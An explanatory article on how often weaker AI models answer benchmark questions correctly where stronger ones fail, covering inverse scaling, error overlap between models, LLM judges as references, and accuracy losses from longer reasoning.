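# When a weaker AI model is right and a stronger one is wrong, and what this means for using the stronger model as a reference

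## What "stronger", "recognise" and "reference" mean

Researchers compare AI models by giving them the same questions and averaging the results. The model with the higher average is usually the safer choice, but it still gets some questions wrong that a lower-scoring model gets right. These questions matter because developers now use highly rated models to mark and rank other models' work, and a marker that gets a question wrong will mark down a correct answer to it.

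*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested two models from Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read images as well as text, on 150 jigsaw questions. Each question shows a picture with a piece missing and asks which of the candidate pieces completes it. One model has 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and the other has 32 billion. In the families the paper tested, scores on whole test sets mostly rise with size. The small model was right and the large one wrong on 44 jigsaws, and the reverse happened on 11. If the large model were shown one of the 44 again with both answers beside it, it might recognise that the small model was right, or it might keep its own answer. The scores cannot show which would happen, because each model answered alone.

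### "Stronger" as an average over tasks

The stronger of two models is the one with the higher average score on a stated set of tasks, and the other is the weaker. The set has to be stated because a different one can reverse the order. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, two leading models of September 2026, are an example. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard test sets) into one scale of general capability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra ahead of Fable on the index as a whole but behind it on the software engineering part. The results in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, are similarly mixed.

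| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 | 164 | Lee |
| The same index, software engineering only | 164 | 167 | Lee |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% | OpenAI |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96.0% | 93.7% | OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions), with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% | OpenAI |
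| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 61.2 | 65.7 | OpenAI |

The Artificial Analysis figure is the hardest to reconcile with a simple ranking. Like Epoch's index, it averages many tests, but it puts Fable 5.1 in front. Which model is stronger therefore depends on which of two reasonable averages is used.

The leaders have changed since. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had replaced them at the top by the time of Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). The order still depends on the task. Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). But Carbon leads Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench,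 a test of business workflows (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*).

A larger model is not always stronger. Saxena and colleagues also tested the Molmo 2 family, which has a 4-billion-parameter version and an 8-billion-parameter version. On BLINK, the visual perception benchmark that contains the jigsaws, the smaller version scores 63.5% and the larger 59.3%, so the smaller model is the stronger one there. Researchers call it inverse scaling when performance on a task falls as models get larger or use more computation.

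Scores also depend on elicitation, which means using prompting, training or tools to get a model to show an ability it has. Saxena and colleagues switched off the models' thinking modes, in which a model reasons at length before it answers, to separate the effect of size from that of extra computation. OpenAI instead listed the best score at any level of effort. A model may fail a question under one setting and pass it under another, so a claim that a weaker model beat a stronger one on some question strictly applies only to the settings used.

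### Four outcomes for two models and one question

Judging whether either model is right requires a ground truth, which is a correct answer that someone has established independently of the two models. Each question then has one of four outcomes. The table shows them for an invented set of 100 questions.

| | Weaker model right | Weaker model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model right | 70 | 15 | 85 |
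| Stronger model wrong | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The 15 questions that only the stronger model answers correctly are stronger-only wins, and the 5 that only the weaker model answers correctly are weaker-only wins. A perfect chooser, which takes the right answer whenever either model has it, would score 70 + 15 + 5 = 90. This is five points more than the stronger model scores, because the chooser also gets the weaker-only wins.

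Real cases can look very different from these round numbers. On the Qwen jigsaws, the small model's accuracy was 84% and the large model's was 62%. Both models solved 82 of the 150 jigsaws, only the small model solved 44, only the large model solved 11, and neither solved 13. A perfect chooser between the two would have solved 137, or 91%.

Counting weaker-only wins requires a question-by-question comparison, because average scores don't determine how many there are. The gap between two averages equals stronger-only wins minus weaker-only wins, here 15 − 5 = 10, and many pairs of numbers have the same difference. Scores of 85 and 75 could also come from 10 stronger-only wins and no weaker-only wins, in which case the weaker model adds nothing. Or they could come from 25 stronger-only wins and 15 weaker-only wins, in which case a perfect chooser would get all 100 questions right.

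When the weaker model scores higher on a benchmark, the averages set a minimum for how often it alone was right. Astra is the stronger model by Epoch's index, but Fable 5.1 leads it by 7.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam. If both models answered the same questions, Fable alone was right on at least 7.8 of every 100. The true number is higher if Astra alone was right on any questions, as it almost certainly was.

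Both models miss 10 of the 100 questions in the table. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on only about 4 (15% of 25%). Two models have correlated errors when they are wrong on the same questions more often than chance predicts, often with the same wrong answer. When they share a wrong answer, people can mistake their agreement for confirmation.

### Producing, picking out and acting

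A model recognises a better answer when it picks that answer over a worse one. This use of "recognise" doesn't imply awareness. Ordinary benchmarks test whether a model can produce the right answer on its own, but a model that fails to do so may still pick the right answer when it sees it next to a wrong one. The answer it finally submits, or the mark it awards, may not follow from that choice.

A model that can produce the right answer to a question may still fail to recognise it when grading. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example, in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, graded other models' answers to mathematics questions. GPT-4 could solve one elementary problem when asked it separately, but the answers it was grading misled it and it graded them wrongly. Over ten questions, each graded twice with the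 order of the two answers swapped, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it first wrote a solution without seeing the other answers and that solution was included in the grading prompt.

These rates are weak evidence about current models, because they come from only ten questions and GPT-4 is long out of date. They do show that picking out is a separate ability and that it depends strongly on elicitation, since the failures fell from 14 to 3 with the same model and questions.

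A model might say that the other answer is better and still submit its own. It might also switch without judging the answers, because a user insists or because the other answer sounds confident. Whether a model changes its answer is therefore weak evidence of whether it recognised which answer was better.

Two rates describe how well the stronger model picks. The recognition rate, *r*, is the share of weaker-only wins on which the stronger model, shown both answers, picks the weaker model's. The wrong-switch rate, *f*, is the share of stronger-only wins on which it does the same and so abandons a correct answer. If the model always acts on its pick, its new score in the running example is

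85 + 5*r* − 15*f*.

A model that always keeps its own answer has *r* = *f* = 0 and stays at 85. One that tosses a coin has both rates at 50% and drops to 80, and one that always defers drops to the weaker model's 75. Even with a recognition rate of 60%, a model with a wrong-switch rate of 20% gains three questions, loses three and stays at 85. The recognition rate means little without the wrong-switch rate, because a model can raise its recognition rate simply by deferring more often.

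### How stronger models became references

A reference is what we measure other answers against. Traditionally, the reference was a ground truth, such as the official key to a multiple-choice test, or the opinion of human raters. Chat assistants made both harder to use. A request for a travel blog post has no single correct answer, and Zheng and colleagues found that the older automatic metrics, which count overlaps between an output and an example answer, were ineffective for open-ended questions. Human ratings worked but were slow and expensive.

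They proposed letting a strong language model do the rating. Others had tried this before, as had some of the same researchers in a blog post, but the 2023 paper tested it systematically and became the usual starting point for the practice. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from writing to mathematics, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 expert-level human raters, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 85% of votes, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. Agreement ranged from about 70% when the two models being compared had similar win rates to nearly 100% when their win rates were far apart. These figures measure agreement with human preference, not with a ground truth. People can prefer a wrong answer, and the mathematics test in the same paper shows that GPT-4 could readily accept one.

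Even so, model judges were clearly convenient. A model can grade thousands of answers quickly and give reasons for each verdict, and a researcher can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt. By December 2024 the field was large enough for a long survey. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) also lists lower cost, saved time and reproducibility among the main advantages.

### Four uses of a reference

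An evaluator who has questions but no official answers can use the stronger model's answers as the answer key and count every match as correct. In the running example, the five weaker-only wins then count as errors, which is one way a fallible reference distorts scores. Li and colleagues note that grading against reference answers can be only as good as those answers.

The stronger model can also serve as an LLM judge, a language model that grades or ranks other models' answers. A judge may score answers one at a time, compare them in pairs or rank a whole list, and Li and colleagues warn that these methods may give different results. A judge that gives one answer 5 points and another 4 may still pick the second in a direct comparison. Judges may also show self-preference, a tendency to overrate their own answers or similar ones. Zheng and colleagues saw hints of this in GPT-4 and Claude-v1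 but had too little data to confirm it.

Models are now routinely used as judges. In its September 2026 announcement, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, although it already had the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Saxena and colleagues used GPT-5.4 only for the 0.4% of responses that their fixed matching rules could not decide. So a judge need not be the strongest model available, and it may be weaker than the model it grades.

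When the stronger model is used as a baseline, its score is the one to beat. In a typical case, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points above Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. Even if both scores had covered the same tasks, a 5.5-point lead would not show how many tasks only the lower-scoring model got right.

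The last use, as a ceiling, often goes unstated. Someone who trains a small model on a large one's answers may report how much of the gap between their scores the small model has closed, which treats the large model's score as 100%. Someone who pairs a stronger model with a weaker one may also assume that the pair can't do better than the stronger model alone. In the running example, that assumption sets the limit at 85 correct answers, even though at least one of the two models is right on 90 questions.

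## How often a weaker model is right where a stronger one is wrong

How often a weaker model is right where a stronger one is wrong depends on the two models, the questions and the settings. Recent studies imply rates from about 2% of tasks for a pair of coding models to about 11% of questions for a pair tested on cancer treatment, and 30% in one category where a smaller model did unusually well. Some of these cases are due to luck, because a model that usually answers a question correctly will sometimes get it wrong.

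### Comparing models question by question

The largest count comes from Saxena and colleagues, who ran the jigsaw comparison described earlier. They tested 19 vision-language models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2). The models ranged from about 1 billion to 241 billion parameters, and each answered the same 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks. They then compared every pair of models within a family, one question category at a time.

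For a question *q*, let c_small(*q*) be 1 if the smaller model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and define c_large(*q*) in the same way. Three numbers then describe each comparison:

- FlipInv = the sum over all questions of c_small(*q*) × (1 − c_large(*q*)), which counts the questions that only the smaller model got right.
- FlipNorm = the sum over all questions of (1 − c_small(*q*)) × c_large(*q*), which counts the questions that only the larger model got right.
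- Net = FlipInv − FlipNorm.

When the smaller model is also the weaker one, FlipInv is the number of weaker-only wins and FlipNorm the number of stronger-only wins.

The researchers counted a comparison as inverse scaling when the category had at least 20 questions and Net was at least 5. Of the 10,434 comparisons with enough questions, 375 (3.6%) qualified. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of comparisons and led by five or more questions in 47.9%.

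In the 375 cases, a smaller model correctly answered 4,342 different questions that a larger one in the same family got wrong. That is 15% of the question pool, but the rate for any one pair can differ, because a question is counted even if this happened in only one case. When a question is counted once for each case it appears in, only the smaller model was right in 8,361 of 66,698 instances, or 12.5%. This is probably high for a typical pair, since the cases were chosen because the smaller model led in them. The totals also leave out the remaining 10,059 comparisons, where only the smaller model will have been right on some questions.

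The table shows four of the cases.

| Category and models | Questions | Only smaller model right | Only larger model right | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, Qwen3-VL 4B and 30B-A3B | 150 | 45 | 9 | 36 |
| Forensic detection, InternVL3.5 2B and 30B-A3B | 132 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Multi-view reasoning, Qwen3-VL 8B and 32B | 133 | 38 | 8 | 30 |
| Mechanics of materials, Gemma 3 4B and 12B | 364 | 73 | 68 | 5 |

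The first row has the highest Net of all 375 cases. The 4B model solved 84% of the jigsaws and the 30B-A3B model 60%, although the 30B-A3B model scores higher on every benchmark except BLINK, which contains the jigsaws. The 4B model solved 45 of the 60 jigsaws that the 30B-A3B model got wrong. The comparison is a little unfair because the larger model uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at each step (the "A3B" in its name). But the 32B model, which uses all of its parameters, scored below the 4B model by nearly as much.

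In the last row, Net is only 5, yet the smaller model alone was right on 73 questions, a fifth of the total.

### When the weaker model is only guessing

The forensic detection questions ask which of four images is a real photograph, so guessing would score 25%. When the researchers reran this comparison, the smaller model scored 23.5% and the larger one 2.3%. The multi-view questions ask whether a camera moved left or right, so guessing would score 50%. On a rerun, the 8B model scored 51.9% and the 32B model 24.1%. In both categories, the smaller model did about as well as guessing and led only because the larger model did much worse. On the jigsaws, by contrast, the 4B model scored far above the 50% expected from guessing between two candidate pieces.

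Of the 133 multi-view questions, the 4B version of Molmo 2 alone was right on 73 and the 8B version alone was right on 58. They were both right or both wrong on only 2. We would expect this pattern if one model nearly always answered "left" and the other nearly always answered "right". A weaker model can therefore be right where a stronger one is wrong without having a reliable way of finding the answer.

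Errors in the answer key can also make a weaker model appear right where a stronger one appears wrong. Three of the paper's authors checked 127 questions that, according to the key, only the smaller model got right. By majority vote, they judged that the larger model had made a real mistake on 84.3% of them, and that the other 15.7% were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key. The sample deliberately included extra questions that a model had flagged as doubtful, so the share of flawed questions is probably lower overall.

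### How many of the cases are reliable

If two models were equally good, each question that only one of them got right would be like a coin toss. In the Jigsaw case, the smaller model would have to win at least 45 of 54 tosses, which has a probability below one in a million. Many of the other cases are much weaker. For example, a smaller model that leads by 8 wins to 3 just reaches the threshold of 5, but it would do at least that well 11% of the time if the two models were equally good.

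Of the 375 cases, 133 pass the usual 5% significance test when taken one at a time. But across 10,434 comparisons, that test could produce more than 500 false alarms even if the two models in each pair were equally good. Saxena and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. After the correction, only 16 of the 375 cases remained significant, while the larger model was significantly better in 2,478 comparisons.

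Another reason for caution is that the researchers chose the 375 cases because the smaller model had done well in them, then used the same answers to test whether it was better. This favored categories in which the smaller model had been lucky, so the researchers call their significance tests exploratory. Their better evidence is that some results recur across separately developed model families. Thirteen categories produced cases in at least three of the four families, and multi-view reasoning did so in all four.

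The smaller model also leads less often as the difference in size grows. If we leave out pairs whose total parameter counts differ by less than a factor of two, 326 cases remain, or 3.3% of comparisons. Between the smallest and largest models of the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families, the smaller led by five or more in only 9 of 666 comparisons.

### When the models reason step by step

The main experiment required short, direct answers. Saxena and colleagues reran both models in all 375 cases with a prompt telling them to think step by step. The larger model then correctly answered 3,640 (43.5%) of the 8,361 questions that only the smaller model had gotten right before.

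Most of the smaller models' leads shrank or disappeared. The smaller model still led by at least five in 96 cases, the larger model led by at least five in 101, and the other 178 fell in between. The change came partly from the larger models, whose accuracy rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points, and partly from the smaller models, whose accuracy fell by 3.9.

The 43.5% figure can easily make step-by-step reasoning look more effective than it was, because a model that answered the lost questions again by guessing would also recover many of them. MME, one of the eight benchmarks, has only yes/no questions, so guessing at random would recover about half, and the larger models recovered 46.2%. Some of the drop in Net may also be regression to the mean, because the researchers picked the cases for their high Net. Separating these effects would require rerunning all the cases with the original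 prompt as well.

On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, only 7.6% of the cases in the main test set remained after the change of prompt, compared with 42.1% on BLINK, which tests visual perception. So, at least for questions that depend on knowledge and calculation, cases where only the weaker model is right when answering directly are a poor guide to what will happen when models reason first, as leading models now usually do.

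### How chance produces weaker-only wins

Suppose that on a particular question the weaker model is right 80% of the time and the stronger model 90% of the time. Call these probabilities p_w and p_s. A weaker-only win requires the weaker model to be right, which has probability p_w, and the stronger model to be wrong, which has probability 1 − p_s. If the two models answer separately, one model's luck does not affect the other's, so the probabilities multiply:

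p_w(1 − p_s) = 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

In a single run, only the weaker model is therefore right 8% of the time. Only the stronger model is right with probability p_s(1 − p_w) = 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. On a test of 100 such questions, we would expect the weaker model to be right where the stronger one is wrong on about 8, and the reverse on about 18, even though the stronger model is more likely to be right on every one.

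Chance can also put the weaker model ahead in a whole category. If the weaker model had an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and the stronger one had an 82% chance, the weaker model would still finish five or more questions ahead in about one test in eight. Someone who compares thousands of categories will find many such results.

Repeated runs can separate luck from a lasting difference. In the 80% and 90% example, the chance that the weaker model is right and the stronger one wrong three times in a row is 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.05%. A question that the weaker model nearly always gets right and the stronger one nearly always gets wrong would easily produce this result. In a large enough test, some questions would also produce it by luck. Among 29,386 questions like the one in the example, we would expect about 15.

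Detecting a small difference in reliability takes many more runs. If each model answers a question 100 times, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 90%, the standard error of the difference is still 5 percentage points, half the size of the gap. A few runs are therefore enough to identify the questions on which the weaker model is much more reliable, but not to rank two models that are both usually right.

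It also matters what changes between runs. Saxena and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next piece of text, so a repeat should give the same answers. But rerunning the same prompts on different hardware reduced Net in the strongest Jigsaw case from 36 to 25. Swapping the order of the two candidate pieces had a larger effect, reducing Net from 30 to 9 in the comparison between the 4B and 32B models. Repeating one prompt a hundred times would not reveal a mistake in the answer key, or that much of the smaller model's lead depended on the order of the options.

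### Rates in coding and medicine

*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) aims to save money, but its results also show how often a weaker model succeeds at practical work where a stronger one fails. GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 30 billion parameters, and GLM-4.7, which has 355 billion, each tried to fix real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A fix counted as correct only if the repaired program passed the benchmark's tests.

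The researchers used these recorded attempts to simulate a cascade, in which the cheaper model tries each task first and the expensive one starts from scratch if the cheaper one fails or runs out of time. They credit the idea to FrugalGPT (2023), an early system that tried increasingly powerful models until an answer met a quality threshold. A wrong answer from a cheap model can sometimes meet such a threshold. The simulated cascade avoided this problem by accepting only fixes that passed the benchmark's tests, but a developer working on a new bug may not have tests that can confirm a fix.

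Of the 466 tasks with complete records for both models, the larger model, GLM-4.7, solved 71.2% alone and the cascade solved 73.4%, a difference of about 10 tasks. At the time limit used for this result, the cascade kept every fix the small model had found, so these 10 are the only tasks in the data that the small model solved and GLM-4.7 did not. They make up 2.1% of all tasks and about 7.5% of the tasks GLM-4.7 failed.

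The researchers also simulated a router, which chooses a model before work begins. It sent tasks rated easy or medium to the small model first and hard ones straight to the large model. The router also solved 73.4%, which implies that none of the 10 tasks solved only by the small model was hard. This fits the small model's overall results, since it solved 62% of easy tasks but only 2% of hard ones, while the large model solved 77% and 36%.

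Zhou and colleagues call the apparent gain tentative because each model tried each task only once. The most useful comparison would be to let GLM-4.7 retry the tasks it failed. If its average chance of solving them on the second try were 7.5%, it would solve about 10 more without the smaller model.

The rate was much higher in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026 on 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment. Of these, 1,586 came from clinical guidelines and 419 from published reports on patients with colorectal cancer. A fixed program marked the answers, and oncologists who checked a sample agreed with its marks 93.1% of the time.

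Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most correct answers, with 34.2%. Minimax M2.7 scored lower on both the guideline questions and the case reports, but it correctly answered about one in six of the questions that Claude got wrong (about 224 questions, or 11.2% of the total). This is the highest figure among the eight possible partners because the researchers chose the model that added the most correct answers to Claude's.

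Some of Minimax's advantage came from questions that ask what further evidence a doctor needs before choosing between treatments. Minimax, the weaker model, got 44.8% of these 69 questions right, and Claude got 17.4%. Minimax was therefore right where Claude was wrong on at least about 19 of them.

The case reports are less convincing evidence. Their answer key records the treatment the patient's doctor chose, and published cases tend to be unusual. A weaker model that matched the key may have matched an uncommon decision without giving better advice.

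### How much the errors of small and large models overlap

How often a weaker model is right where a stronger one is wrong depends heavily on how much their mistakes overlap. In the previous section's invented example, this happened on 5 of 100 questions. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, it would have happened on about 11, because the weaker model would have been right on 75% of the 15 questions the stronger one missed.

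Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, measured how this overlap changes with model size. They trained 90 small image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes. In one of their two model designs, the smallest model had 22,000 parameters and got 41.7% of the test images right, while the largest had 4.7 million and got 75.3% right.

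The researchers measured overlap in errors with the Jaccard index, which is the number of images both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. A value of 1 means the models missed exactly the same images, and 0 means they missed none in common. The index for the smallest and largest models was 0.35. It would have been 0.42 if the small model had never been right where the large one was wrong, and 0.21 if their errors had been unrelated.

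The small model missed 58.3% of the images and the large one missed 24.7%. With an index of 0.35, both models missed about 21.5%, which leaves about 3.2% that only the large model missed. That is roughly 320 of the 10,000 test images, or 13% of the large model's errors. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the small model alone would have been right on about 10.3% of the images, more than three times as many.

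Alnemari and colleagues describe their result as a change in the identity of 65% of errors. This description is easy to misread because most of the mismatch is images that the small model got wrong and the large one got right, as we would expect from a less accurate model.

Training also involves chance. Two copies of the smallest model, trained from different random starting points, had an index of 0.70. By the same calculation, each copy was right where the other was wrong on about 10% of all the test images, although the two were equally accurate on average. Some of the 3.2% may therefore come from chance in training rather than from size. Running two finished models repeatedly would not reveal this, because each would keep making the mistakes it had learned.

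Neighbouring sizes had more errors in common, with an index between 0.65 and 0.72. Errors were also more alike between models of similar size but different designs than between small and large models of the same design. The study used only one dataset and classifiers thousands of times smaller than current language models, so the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over.

### Questions lost between versions

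A new version of a model can also get questions wrong that the old version got right. Machine-learning researchers have called these negative flips. Zhang and colleagues included two generations of Google's Gemini for this reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, got 23.0% of the 1,586 guideline questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in February 2026 and marketed as an improvement, got 15.8%.

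The fall in the average means that the newer model lost at least 114 more questions than it gained. It improved on two types of question, both of which require moving a patient to a different part of the guidelines or a different treatment pathway, and gained about 18 questions there. It must therefore have lost at least 132 questions of the other types, and more if it also gained any of those.

Much of the loss coincided with the newer model committing to a treatment more readily. About 84% of the guideline questions require the model to ask for more information, but the newer model stopped to ask for evidence only 4 times, compared with 155 for the older one. Google describes the newer model as better, but it did worse on this test, so an evaluator who switched to the newest Gemini as a reference here would have made the reference worse.

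A model's average score can stay stable from one version to the next while its marks on individual questions change. GLM-5 got 32.2% of the guideline questions right and its successor GLM-5.1 got 32.5%, a difference well within chance. Yet the two versions received the same mark (correct, partly correct or incorrect) on only about 80% of the benchmark's questions.

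## Why the stronger model gets these questions wrong

Luck explains some of the questions that only a weaker model gets right. On others, stronger models make the same mistake repeatedly, so something in the question or in their training must be causing it. A stronger model that is marked wrong may still be able to answer the question. It may get it right when the question is worded differently, and sometimes it gave the right answer but the marking program missed it.

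### Four causes from an early contest

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest that offered money for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. The organisers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, most of which had learned only to predict the next word of a text. On ten of the 11 tasks, they gave each model a few possible answers and checked which one it rated most probable, rather than having it write an answer. Paid workers agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of the examples they checked, so errors in the answer key explain little of the result.

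The organisers identified four likely causes of these errors. One is that memorised text overrides an instruction. One contest item asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and gives the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models increasingly chose "fonder", the proverb's ending, and GPT-4 did worse on this task than every GPT-3 model. Another item redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The correct answer is then 4, but larger models lean towards 3. The smallest model in every series did better than random guessing on the redefinition task. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that smaller models rely less on what they have memorised and more on the prompt.

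Training a model to follow instructions doesn't necessarily solve this. In one task, models had to copy a sentence with a small mistake, such as a misspelled word. Larger models tended to correct the mistake, and the problem was worse in two model series that developers had trained further using human ratings.

A second cause is imitation of bad patterns in the training text. Suppose that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that he doesn't have a dog. It follows that he doesn't have a pet. People often get this form of argument wrong, and a model that learns from their writing may learn the error too. In most model series, the smaller models scored close to 100% on such questions and the larger ones close to 0%. But the right answer to every question in the set was "Yes", so a small model could get a perfect score by always giving that answer, without following the logic.

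Larger models may also do an easier task than the one they were given. The contest's example is "A beagle is not a type of", followed by a choice between "dog" and "pigeon". Small models picked roughly at random, so they were right about half the time. Many larger ones did worse, apparently because they linked "beagle" to "dog" but didn't account for the "not".

The last cause is a set of correct but misleading examples. One task shows the model ten bets, each with a correct verdict on whether taking it was a good decision. In all ten, the good bets happened to win and the bad ones happened to lose. The model then reads about David, who had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and who won. His expected result was

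0.06 × $5 − 0.94 × $50 = −$46.70,

so he made a bad decision. Larger models often said that he had made a good one, because in the examples everyone who won had decided well. Small models again did about as well as guessing.

In the beagle and betting tasks, then, the stronger models had learned just enough to be consistently wrong.

### What larger and newer models did on the same tasks

If partial learning causes these errors, further learning might remove them. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training computation of any model in the contest. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, and rose throughout on one.

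Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the easy task nor the real one, medium-sized models can do only the easy one, and the largest can ignore the easy task and do the real one. They did not test this explanation directly. A U-shaped result doesn't mean the largest model is the best. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones on the proverb, copying and "not" tasks, which Wei and colleagues count as U-shaped.

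Adding a single solved example to the prompt also helped. The largest model improved on all four remaining tasks, and as model size increased, accuracy on each task either fell and then rose or stayed flat. When the example also showed the reasoning and the models wrote out their own, PaLM models of every size answered questions like the pet-and-dog one almost perfectly.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3, on nine of the contest's tasks. All three scored above 98% on the pet-and-dog type of question, and most were nearly perfect on the tasks with misleading examples. More reasoning usually helped or made no difference, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on the proverb task when it reasoned at length than when it didn't. The paper did not compare small and large models,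 so it cannot show whether inverse scaling with size has disappeared. But where scores are close to 100%, a smaller model has almost no room to do better.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning for longer can also make a model get questions wrong. Gema and colleagues designed new tasks to produce this effect and tested nine models on them: three from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, two from the Qwen team, and DeepSeek R1.

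In one question, the user has a board game and a video game and asks how many games that makes. The question also includes probabilities for whether the games are imported (13%) and who gave them (61%), and a friend's guess that the total is probably even and no more than 38. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words), it multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26, noting that 26 is even and below 38. It had considered the right answer at least twice before dropping it. Models sometimes do something similar when they point out a flaw in a question and answer it anyway.

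The researchers generated 2,500 questions of this kind, each containing one to five distracting statements. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of them right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on the questions with five distracting statements. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much steadier, although its reasoning was also shorter.

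Opus 4's decline is better evidence than R1's that longer reasoning causes errors. Gema and colleagues used two methods to compare reasoning lengths. In the first, they asked the model for a particular amount of reasoning. In the second, they set no amount, collected five answers to each question and sorted them from shortest to longest reasoning. R1's large fall in accuracy appeared only with the second method. A model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so the extra length may not have caused R1's errors. Opus 4's accuracy fell with both methods, so asking it to reason more probably did make it less accurate.

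The effect also depended on the model and the type of distraction. When the researchers inserted pieces of Python code instead of numbers and asked for more reasoning, Opus 4 dropped from near-perfect accuracy to about 80%, but o3 improved.

Some of the errors resemble the one with the memorised proverb. One question gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to apply its mathematics. Adding irrelevant statements to questions like this made o3 more accurate, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

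In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study had the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Showing it the habits and grades of eight or 16 other students removed the decline. This also worked for most of the other models, but not for o3-mini.

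When models chose how long to reason about logic-grid puzzles, longer reasoning was also associated with lower accuracy. The results were mixed when the researchers set the length, so part of the association may arise because models write more when they are stuck.

The harm was limited to some kinds of question. Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 showed no clear decline on four ordinary sets of arithmetic problems, one of which contains irrelevant information. Distractions about unrelated subjects such as philosophy had almost no effect on the counting questions.

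*Lost in the Noise* (2026) also sorted answers by length, using other benchmarks. Without added distractions, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. When misleading material was added to the prompt, longer answers were less accurate for every model on every benchmark. This suggests that the problem extends beyond the counting puzzles, but sorting answers by length cannot show whether the extra length causes the errors or is a symptom of what does.

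Extra computation can also take the form of self-consistency, which collects several answers to a problem and keeps the most common one. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) tested this method on newer models, using 100 problems and 20 answers to each. GPT-5.2 solved 18 of the 22 problems classed as hard but missed 10 of the 78 classed as easy. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14 hard problems but missed 18 easy ones. Its overall accuracy fell, though by too little to distinguish from chance.

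Both of these studies date from January 2026, so they cannot show what the leading models of late 2026 do.

### Do larger models write too much?

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, argues that larger models get some questions wrong because they write too much. He tested 31 models, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. For each problem he calculated

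gap = accuracy of the small models − accuracy of the large models,

where small means at most 10 billion parameters and large means at least 70 billion. According to the appendix, a problem counted as inverse scaling if the gap was more than five percentage points. This was true of 115 problems, or 7.7%, and the average gap on them was 28.4 points.

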